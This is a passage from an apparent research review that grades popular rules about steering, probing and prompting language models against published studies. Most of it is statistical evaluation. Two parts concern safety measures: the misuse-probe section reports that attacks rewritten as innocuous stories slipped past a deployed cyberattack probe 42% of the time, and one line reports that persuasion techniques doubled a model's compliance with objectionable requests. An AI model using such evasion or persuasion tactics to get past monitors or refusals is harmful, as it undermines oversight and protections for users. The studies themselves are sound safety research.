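5. For steering, adding (2, 0) to a false statement gives precisely the activation of the matching true one. Adding (1, −1) also gets there, but since (1, −1) = (2, 0) − (1, 1), it makes the statement less formal too.

In general, if both classes spread out around their means in the same bell-shaped way, with covariance Σ, the best linear detector is

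w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means. It matches the difference of means in direction if the spread is equal in all directions, and activations are rarely that tidy. The argument also needs the other property to be unrelated to truth. If the true statements in the training data happen to be more formal, the means differ in formality as well, and steering with their difference changes both.

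The birth-year experiment addressed a different question, but it bears on this rule. As the ridge penalty grows, the variance has less influence on the probe's weights, which become proportional to the covariance with the target. For a yes-or-no label, the weights then point in the direction of the difference of means. Raising the penalty therefore moves the probe from a pure detector toward something like a mean difference. The pure detector was useless for intervention, as the rule predicts, but intermediate penalties gave the best results. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output.

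Tiwari and colleagues show why a probe's accuracy doesn't determine which direction to intervene on. When they varied the penalty on a logistic-regression probe, its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most heavily weighted features changed almost completely. At the strongest penalty, only 7% of the features on either the original list or the new one appeared on both. Their main probe predicts activations from labels rather than labels from activations, which amounts to a difference of means when the data is balanced. Intervening along that probe's direction did change the model's answers.

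The evidence supports the rule within limits, but its grade is low. It loses one level for indirectness, because birth years aren't a yes-or-no concept, and one for imprecision, because there are so few tests. The part of the rule about detection rests mainly on the geometry, and neither study compares the two methods as detectors on new data.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

A filter that flags dangerous requests has to classify new requests correctly, whether or not the model itself uses the direction the filter reads. Rules about detection therefore don't require evidence that the model uses the direction, but they do require the signal to stay accurate when the inputs change. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noticed that in one dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the AI's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.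 A probe could score well on that dataset by reading only the final character, and would fail once someone trimmed the ends of the texts.

Their study mainly tested whether SAE features make better probes than raw activations. The idea is reasonable because, if each feature stands for one concept, a probe built on a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental correlations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on topics from grammar to the sports that athletes play, ran them through Gemma-2-9B, and replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

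The researchers put serious effort into the baselines, trying five methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, with ten settings for each. For every dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. This imitates a practitioner who can choose any available method but can't see the test answers.

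With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very uneven classes. They also did no better than logistic regression when the researchers corrupted up to half the labels. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs. One feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

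An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues worked out how such a result could arise. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while the baselines still used one token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a good way to use the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

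Moderate-grade evidence contradicts the rule. The grade drops one level for indirectness because the study covers two mid-sized models and SAEs from 2024, and newer designs seemed to do slightly better. Google DeepMind has since published negative results on SAEs too. SAEs may still help people see what a probe responds to, although the researchers found the same punctuation problem by running logistic regression over a large body of text.

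### Which layer and token to read

The habit of using middle layers is better supported for detection than for steering. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their baselines did best at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at 48% depth. An earlier study that Tiwari and colleagues build on could best read an instructed true-or-false answer at layer 21 in the same model and at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Reading from the middle layers is supported within limits. The evidence is graded moderate, lowered one level because the broadest test covers only one model.

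These results are averages, and the best layer depends on the measure. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Interventions may work best at yet another layer. Swapping birth years, for example, worked best at layer 8 of 32.

Most probing studies read the last token, since by then the model has processed everything before it. This works for short texts, but probes that weigh all the tokens can do better. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on ordinary classification datasets with Gemma-2-9B. A probe that learns how much attention to give each token had a median AUROC of about 0.975, against 0.944 for logistic regression on the last token. The attention probe also contains a small neural network, so its advantage may not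 come entirely from using all the tokens. "Read the last token" is supported within limits as a default that takes little compute. The grade is low because the reason for the attention probe's advantage is uncertain and the advantage comes from one group's comparison.

### Pooling over long texts

The same Google DeepMind team built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed probes now used in Gemini products. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to check the prompt. Long prompts make detection difficult. Some of the test prompts contained over 900,000 tokens of ordinary code with a harmful request inserted at the beginning, near the end or at the very end.

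Probe scores are usually combined by scoring every token and taking the mean. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt the mean is 4.5, which clearly raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt it is about −1.0, the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the maximum gives 10 in both cases, but in a long prompt any one of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens could set off a false alarm.

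Kramár and colleagues measured both problems. All but the last probe in this table learned from short prompts only:

| How the probe combines tokens | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest point of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
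| Maximum over single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention-weighted mean in 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe may be weaker than it should be. On the ordinary datasets, the team's linear probe did much worse than other researchers' logistic regression (0.814 against 0.944). The team blames a training setup tuned for larger probes. But poor training can't explain the jump from 14% to 99%, which comes from the averaging.

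The evidence contradicts the default of averaging over all tokens for long texts. The grade is moderate because the failure is very large, but the evidence covers only one kind of misuse and one model. Taking the maximum instead is supported within limits, with a low grade, because it finds the attacks but a version with more attention heads also raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging within short windows and then taking the highest average is a better starting point. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

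Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the error by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical start. The linear probe's error was 0.064 and the best design's was 0.025, so working on how the probe combines tokens is a better use of limited time than trying more starting points.

They used the middle layer without testing that choice. Their best setup used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either one alone, though the error bars were wide. When another model rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the windowed probe still missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

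## Do popular prompting tips work, and for how long?

Prompting tips are easier to test than rules about steering or probing, because a researcher can ask the same questions many times with and without the tip and compare the scores. Wharton Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, did this in four "Prompting Science" reports in 2025, which cover politeness, step-by-step reasoning, offers of payment and threats, and expert roles. As of May 2026, the group's publication list, *Research and Insights*, had no fifth report on such tips.

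### Large swings and a flat average

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which people with PhDs in the subject score about 65%. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt wording. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 runs, 36% in at least 90 runs and 47% in at least 51.

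Whether a tip seems to work can depend on the pass mark, which is the share of repeated attempts a model must get right for a question to count as passed. Telling GPT-4o-mini how to format its answer raised its score by 12.1 points at the strictest mark and lowered it by an insignificant 1.5 points at the loosest. If the instruction takes a question from 60 right answers in 100 to all 100, the score rises at the strictest mark but not at the loosest, because the question had already passed there.

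The team tested politeness by comparing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and a different question 63 points more often with the other. Over the whole test, these differences nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o's overall scores with the two wordings were within 4 points of each other at every pass mark, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with the polite wording, but only at the loosest pass mark.

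Some swings on single questions are just noise. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the gap between two sets of n runs has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is 7 points for 100 runs and 14 for 25. A 63-point gap over 100 runs is therefore almost certainly real. The later Wharton reports used 25 runs. Among 198 questions of that kind, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 40 points somewhere, and the largest gain in the report on tips and threats was 36. Someone who sees a phrase rescue one answer has learned very little about the next question.

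### Politeness and rudeness

A test with few questions can also give misleading results. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The test had 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test for a longer paper of the same name (2026), the gap shrank to 0.4 points. They also tried seven tones on 570 general-knowledge questions and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the tones.

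| Model | Flattering | Polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Ordinary politeness changed scores by at most about 2 points in either direction, but extreme prompts had larger effects. A death threat lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, and effusive praise lowered Flash Lite's by 10, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better when threatened. For most of the models, the significance tests compared repeated runs on the same questions, so they show that the pattern recurs on those questions but give weaker evidence that it would hold for new ones.

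*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for rudeness. Across three models, very rude prompts led to worse results than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, although many of the differences were small.

The evidence contradicts the advice that being polite gets more accurate answers. This evidence has a low grade because we took off one level for inconsistent results between models and another for indirectness, since nearly all the tests use multiple-choice questions. The evidence supports the advice to avoid abusive language within limits, also with a low grade.

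Tone can affect whether a model complies with a request more than it affects accuracy, so a phrase that doesn't improve accuracy may still make the model less likely to refuse. In a separate study, Wharton Generative AI Labs found that classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%.

### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

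Vogel's tipping test measured only answer length. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues measured accuracy in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). They tried eight additions to the prompt, including offers of a $1,000 tip and a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to kick a puppy, and "This is very important to my career!" Five OpenAI and Google models answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, another hard test. They answered each question 25 times with each addition.

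Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, and 14 of those came from two Gemini Flash models. The career appeal shifted Gemini 2.0 Flash's GPQA score by 4 points. A long story about a mother's cancer treatment raised the same model's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 points but produced no similar gain in the other models. An email threatening to shut the model down lowered the Gemini scores because the models responded to the email instead of the question.

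The best-known evidence for emotional appeals comes from Li and colleagues, who reported a relative improvement of 115% in 2023. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the gain from the published scores in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*. The 115% figure came from the best of the eleven emotional phrases that Li and colleagues tested. Averaged over all eleven, the gain was 4.42% on the hardest group of tasks and 2.58% over all benchmarks. A relative gain of 2.58% would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 51.3%.

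Choosing the best phrase after testing would produce an apparent gain even if no phrase worked. If eleven useless phrases each had a random error of 3 points, the best of them would seem to add almost 5 points on average.

Vaugrante and colleagues also ran a replication in June 2024. They tested five techniques on six models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, using 750 reasoning tasks. They selected the tasks by hand, because many benchmark questions contain mistakes, and checked the grading by hand too. Emotional appeals and expert roles each raised accuracy by about 1%, and "think step by step" did not raise it at all. An earlier study had found worse answers for users described as poorly educated, but in this replication, describing the user as well or poorly educated made no significant difference. Only repeating the task brought a significant overall gain, and only in the two Llama 3 models.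 With 150 tasks per benchmark, even a gain of 8.7 points for one model was not significant, so the pooled results deserve more weight than any single comparison.

Forecasting gives a different kind of test, because the answers lie in the future and can't be in the training data. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a plain one on 100 questions about events in late 2024, using four models. They scored each forecast p against the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) with the Brier score:

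BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would earn 0.25. The models averaged about 0.21. Offering a tip worsened the score by 0.006 and an emotional appeal worsened it by 0.004, while "take a deep breath" improved it by 0.005. None of these differences was significant.

Only two prompts had a significant effect in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. One of them asked for Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, and it raised the score by 0.030, where higher is worse. Asking the model to first consider how often similar events had happened helped slightly, but only in a simpler, less robust analysis. In a second study with six models, combining the most promising prompts did not reliably improve the forecasts, and a prompt written by expert human forecasters made them worse.

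A few results support emotional wording. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that encouragement and joy tended to raise one model's accuracy, but positive emotion also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that more intense emotion made only a modest further difference.

The evidence contradicts the claims that offering tips, making threats or appealing to emotion makes answers more accurate in general. Its grade is moderate, reduced one level for indirectness because most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025. None of the larger studies repeated Vogel's measurement of answer length, so offering a tip may still produce a longer answer.

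### Expert roles

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published guidance that assigns the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, tested this practice on six models. It used the GPQA questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry, again running each question 25 times.

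No expert role reliably improved any model's GPQA score, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with five expert roles, by 8.9 points in the case of an engineer. These gains don't prove that expert roles help, because a few odd results are to be expected with twelve prompts, six models and two tests. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points on GPQA from playing a young child "who thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up".

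Giving a model the wrong role can hurt its performance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in about 10.6 of every 25 runs, usually citing a lack of expertise. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, which is slightly more favorable than Wharton's result. But adding irrelevant details to the role sometimes lowered scores by almost 30 points.

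Users may assign a role for reasons other than accuracy on exam questions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real requests in which users had assigned a role, both with and without that role. An AI judge scored the answers. With the role, expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points on a 100-point scale in four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but barely rose in Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

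Compliance with explicit instructions fell in all eight, by 17 to 30 points. In one example, the model was asked to write a heart-failure guideline without commas. When it played a cardiologist, its answer was more expert but included commas. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 1,140 open-ended questions, where expert roles made answers deeper but less clear.

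The evidence contradicts the claim that an expert role makes factual answers more accurate. Its grade is moderate, lowered one level for inconsistency. The claim that a role makes open-ended answers more expert in content is supported within limits, but the grade is low because results differ across models and AI judges did the scoring. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton reports, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less for facts than people first assumed but are "still immensely useful" for changing the kind of response.

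### Step-by-step reasoning

"Let's think step by step" once had a large effect. The 2022 paper that introduced the phrase reported an average improvement of about 36% across 17 models. In 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues found no improvement. Models had begun to write out their reasoning unprompted. GPT-4o's answers in the 2024 test averaged 531 characters without the phrase and 931 with it, but its accuracy was practically the same.

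The second Wharton report reached a similar conclusion. Asking a model to reason step by step brought modest average gains in models without built-in reasoning, but made their answers more variable. Models that already had built-in reasoning gained marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference on school mathematics. The phrase raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. The gains were smaller for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, which rose from 83.8% to 86.1%, and for Qwen2.5 7B, which rose from 88.6% to 90.9%.

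Reasoning can still help even when the phrase adds little. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, separated the effect of the phrase from the effect of reasoning by comparing step-by-step answers with two baselines. In the first, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the second, they wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room to reason.

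With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model had ignored the request for a bare answer on most questions. If w is the share of answers that ran past 16 tokens, then

gain over a requested answer ≈ (1 − w) × gain over a forced answer

For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79, so the formula predicts a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The formula worked well on mathematics but failed on a test whose answers are often long names, because a long response on that test doesn't necessarily contain reasoning.

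Across 29 smaller open models, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons, and only 4 had constrained the direct answer, so much of the earlier disagreement about which models benefit may come from the baseline.

The tip is supported within limits, as it helps models that would otherwise answer immediately. The evidence is graded moderate, down one level for indirectness, because the strongest results come from mathematics. The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and no longer allow reasoning to be switched off, so the phrase adds little for them.

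### Repeating the question

Pasting the prompt twice is one of the better-supported tips. A transformer processes text from left to right, so tokens at the start of a prompt can't draw on anything that comes later. If the background comes before the question, the model processes the background without any information from the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole prompt.

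In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) at Google tested whether repeating the prompt improves answers from Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. With reasoning off, repetition beat the single prompt in 47 of 70 tests and lost in none, and it did not make the answers longer. With reasoning on, the effect was neutral to slightly positive. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often learn to restate the request anyway.

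Results are less consistent for small models. *PARTREP* (2026) found an average gain of 1.6 points for Qwen 2.5-3B, but repetition lowered the model's scores on two general-knowledge tests. Given these results and the 2024 replication, in which only the Llama 3 models gained, the rule is supported within limits. The grade is low. It was reduced one level for inconsistency and another for indirectness, since the best results require switching off the reasoning that current flagship models use.

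### How tips age

The decline of "think step by step" shows that a tip can be right when people start to repeat it and nearly useless two years later. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) looked for the same pattern in programming. They ran an older and a newer model from each of three families on 195 Python tasks, three times per task, and counted the solutions that passed the tests. The table shows the average change relative to a plain prompt, with the older model first.

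| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | Mistral 7B → Mistral Large | Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples of input and output | +10.2% → +2.8% | +11.0% → +11.8% | −5.5% → +2.4% |
| "Step by step" | −1.2% → −2.0% | +10.0% → −3.8% | −3.2% → −1.3% |
| "Step by step", with right and wrong examples | +8.2% → +9.3% | +6.6% → +12.2% | −5.1% → +6.4% |
| "Step by step", with the reasoning in code | −7.3% → −3.2% | +7.9% → −4.2% | +0.5% → −1.7% |

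These are small numbers of tasks. The 10.2% gain for GPT-3.5 is about eight more tasks solved out of 195, and the study has no significance tests. Mistral 7B's gain from examples ranged from 7% to 18% between runs. Mistral Large is about 17 times bigger than Mistral 7B, so size may explain the changes in that family just as well as age does.

Even so, the tips' effects clearly didn't change in the same way across model families. Examples lost most of their value in the GPT pair, kept it in the Mistral pair and went from harmful to slightly helpful in the Qwen pair. The general claim that tips lose their effect in newer models is supported within limits, but its grade is low, with one level taken off for inconsistency and one for imprecision. All three newer models date from 2024, so their percentages are not a guide to the models current in late 2026.

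### Information and tone

Prompting tips are probably more likely to last if they give the model information it couldn't otherwise have, such as an example of the expected output or a function signature (the line of code that gives a function's name and the arguments it takes). Promising the model money, complimenting it or telling it to take a deep breath doesn't add that kind of information.

The programming results fit this fairly well. In all three newer models, the two additions with examples beat the plain prompt, and the two without examples did worse. The older models don't follow the pattern, since examples hurt Qwen2 and bare instructions helped Mistral 7B. Rudyk and colleagues were partly replicating a study by Khojah and colleagues, which found that function signatures and examples had the clearest effect on whether code worked, while roles and step-by-step instructions had no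 significant effect. The size of the benefit from examples is less certain, because on the same 195 tasks they added 3.9 points to GPT-4o's pass rate in the original study and 1.3 in the replication.

Adding worked examples to a prompt can make a model worse at mathematics. In experiments by Pushkin and colleagues, examples from the benchmark's own training set lowered Mathstral's score from 83.8% to no higher than 74.2%. With examples that Mathstral had written itself, the score was 83.6%. The drop therefore probably came from the style of the human examples, which the model had to imitate while solving the problem. The examples also had little to add, because a school mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a programming task that depends on the rest of a project leaves the model much more to guess.

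The measured effect of examples also depends on whether the test lets the model write freely. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions, each with only its final answer, before a mathematics problem, average accuracy fell by 5.7 points if the models could write freely and rose by 2.9 points if they couldn't. Such examples can show a model what format to use, but here they also nearly stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%.

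Repetition doesn't fit the distinction between informative tips and tone tips, because it adds no information but still helps some models. The evidence gives limited support to the rule that informative tips last longer than tone tips. It gets a low grade because of these exceptions and because the only study across model generations used older models. The rule works better as narrower advice to supply facts or requirements that the model lacks. Not all tone tips lost their effect over time, either, since the recalculated gain from emotional phrases was already tiny in 2023.

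### Does a role "activate" expert knowledge?

People often explain these tips with claims about the model's internals, for instance that a role activates expert knowledge or that a threat makes the model concentrate. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tones may tune internal reasoning modes. These studies recorded only prompts and responses, so they did not test these explanations.

The accuracy results neither confirm nor rule out the claims about model internals. A role prompt might strongly change a model's activations without changing which option it picks, and a higher score might come from a longer answer or a tidier format. The explanation for repetition is better grounded because the left-to-right limit is part of the transformer's design, but the scores alone don't show that this limit explains the gain.

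A direct test would use an open model and questions it answers correctly only when the prompt includes the role. Researchers would record the model's activations with and without the role, add the difference to a run without the role, and check whether the model then answers correctly. They would need to repeat this with an irrelevant role, such as a chef for a physics question, to find out whether the role's expertise mattered.

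## How often do the rules hold up, and what predicts it?

Researchers have tested 29 of the 31 rules judged so far. About half of those held up, each only within limits.

### The verdicts so far

The table lists each rule in its general form. Some narrower versions received a different verdict, such as the claim that, in a small model, steering can shift sentiment further than a prompt can.

| Area | Rule | Verdict | Grade |
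|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Collect 50 to 100 contrast pairs | Supported within limits | Low |
| Steering | Use the middle layer | Mixed | Low |
| Steering | Start at 75% depth, try five layers either side | Supported within limits | Low |
| Steering | Stay out of the first quarter | Supported within limits | Low |
| Steering | Steer a band of layers at once | Untested | – |
| Steering | Steer at half the typical activation | Supported within limits | Very low |
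| Steering | More strength gives more effect | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Steering | Start at 1.0, then double or halve | Supported within limits | Very low |
| Steering | Larger models have a narrower usable range | Mixed | Very low |
| Steering | A good vector works on most inputs (nine in ten) | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Steering | A method that worked on a few models works on others | Contradicted | Moderate |
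| Steering | Inject two vectors at different layers | Mixed | Low |
| Steering | Steering controls a model better than a good prompt | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Steering | How the vector is computed hardly matters | Mixed | Low |
| Steering | Don't steer facts or complex reasoning | Untested | – |
| Probing | An accurate probe shows that the model uses the concept | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Probing | Detect with logistic regression, intervene with the difference of means | Supported within limits | Low |
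| Probing | SAE features make better probes | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Probing | Read from the middle layers | Supported within limits | Moderate |
| Probing | Read the last token | Supported within limits | Low |
| Probing | Average over all tokens, even in long texts | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Probing | In long texts, take the maximum instead | Supported within limits | Low |
| Prompting | Be polite to get accurate answers | Contradicted | Low |
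| Prompting | Avoid abusive language | Supported within limits | Low |
| Prompting | Offer tips, make threats or appeal to emotion | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Prompting | Assign an expert role for factual accuracy | Contradicted | Moderate |
| Prompting | Assign an expert role for deeper open-ended answers | Supported within limits | Low |
| Prompting | Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Supported within limits | Moderate |
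| Prompting | Repeat the prompt | Supported within limits | Low |
| Prompting | Tips lose their effect in newer models | Supported within limits | Low |
| Prompting | Informative tips outlast tone tips | Supported within limits | Low |

The evidence supports 15 rules within limits, contradicts ten and is mixed for four. Counting only the supported ones as having held, the share is 15 out of 29, or 52%. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a 95% confidence interval around a share p of n cases, gives

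(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Here the interval runs from 34% to 69%, so the data fit a world where a third of such rules hold about as well as one where two thirds do. When the share is near one half, the interval reaches roughly 0.98/√(n + 3.84) on either side. If six of 12 rules held, it would run from 25% to 75%, and if 12 of 24 held, from 31% to 69%. Getting it down to 10 points either side would take about 92 rules.

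Even that understates the uncertainty, because the formula treats the rules as independent when one study often bears on several of them, as Billa's does on the layer rules. The share also depends on the definition of "held". Counting mixed verdicts as well would raise it to 66%, while requiring support without limits would lower it to zero. Three of the rules that held (taking the maximum, and the two about how tips age) are closer to corrections of folklore than to folklore. Without them, the share is 12 out of 26, or 46%.

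The grades show a clearer pattern than the verdicts. Nine of the ten contradicted rules have moderate evidence against them, but only two of the 15 supported rules have moderate evidence in their favour. This probably has two causes. Better tests may be more likely to contradict a rule, in which case some of the weakly supported rules will fail when someone tests them properly. A sweeping rule is also easier to refute than to support, because one large study can refute it, but supporting it takes evidence from across its whole scope.

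### Why the share doesn't describe all folklore

These rules are not a random sample, because researchers tend to test rules that are famous or look wrong. The advice to offer a chatbot a tip fits both descriptions. A surprising failure is also easier to publish than a confirmation of common practice.

Suppose 60 out of 100 rules are sound. If researchers test 30% of the sound rules and 60% of the unsound ones, they will confirm 18 and refute 24, so only 43% of the tested rules hold up. If they publish every refutation but only two thirds of the confirmations, the share that holds up in published work drops to one third, even though every test was correct. These numbers are invented, and some biases would raise the share instead, such as researchers' interest in showing that their own methods work. The share of all folklore that holds up could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

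### Retests of published claims

Claims that researchers stated precisely and tested before publishing can also prove narrower when retested. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) retested the findings of a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues about prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall the fact and write "Apple" or copy "Google" from the false statement.

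The original paper traced the outcome to a few attention heads. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The retest found a problem with the data, which was supposed to cover only facts the model knew. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly. After Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts, they reproduced most of the main findings in both original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2 small, increasing attention to the false word raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

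The result was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about the size of the larger Pythia. Switching off the head that most favoured the false word, or boosting the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time with no change to its heads, roughly the rate the intervention had achieved. Much of the copying was apparently a response to seeing the same sentence twice. The results also depended on the topic. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contain the answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. In most other topics, the model still usually gave the false word after the intervention. On the scale used for the rules,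 the 2024 findings would be rated as supported within limits.

#### Tools overtaken by a newer model

Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Survives the Next Model?* whether published tools built around language models were still worth using. They examined 35 papers from ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference, each describing one such tool. For each paper, they had a model write a replacement prompt from the paper's text and a few examples. They then gave that prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the tool had used, with no external tools and only one attempt.

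The single prompt beat the published tool in 13 of the 35 papers (37%), lost in 13 and had mixed results in nine. It therefore won or had mixed results in 63% of them. The sample is small, so the confidence interval around the 37% is wide, from 23% to 54%. The scoring favoured the prompt slightly, because Salsabil and colleagues wrote two versions for each paper and used the better result. In one of the 13 wins, a program-repair task, the prompt scored 66% on Java against the tool's 86% but did better in the other ten programming languages.

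The tools may have worked exactly as reported on the older models, so these aren't failed replications. The study also didn't run the tools on Sonnet 4.6, where some might still have helped. It does show that a correct result can stop being useful within a year, much as "think step by step" did.

The type of tool seems to matter. All three tools that generated several candidate answers and picked one did worse than the single prompt, as did five of the nine that split the task into reasoning steps. But only one of the eight tools that supplied extra facts about a software project did clearly worse. This resembles the pattern in prompting tips, where tips that add information seem to stay useful longer than tips that tell the model how to think. Describing the original method in the prompt didn't reliably help, improving the result for 12 papers and worsening it for 14.

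### Two ideas with longer histories

The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 blog post, is now a standard research tool. It assumes that earlier layers already use the format the model's output step expects. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer. Billa found that at the last layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens read the right answer for 0.2% of geography prompts and the tuned lens for 57.6%. On Gemma-2-2B, the correction did not fix the last layer.

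Dotsinski and colleagues also had trouble with the plain lens. On Llama 3.1 8B, it showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final score appeared in the last layer. They couldn't tell whether the lens was failing or Llama worked differently from the older models.

The tuned lens, the corrected version, was nevertheless worse at choosing where to steer. On Gemma-2-2B, for four of Billa's five concept families, steering at the layer picked by the plain lens gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect, while the tuned lens's choices gave between −2% and 88%. This is probably because a steering vector passes through the model's real output step, without any trained correction. So the plain lens predicts fairly well where steering will change the next word, even though it is unreliable for reading what a model has computed by a given layer.

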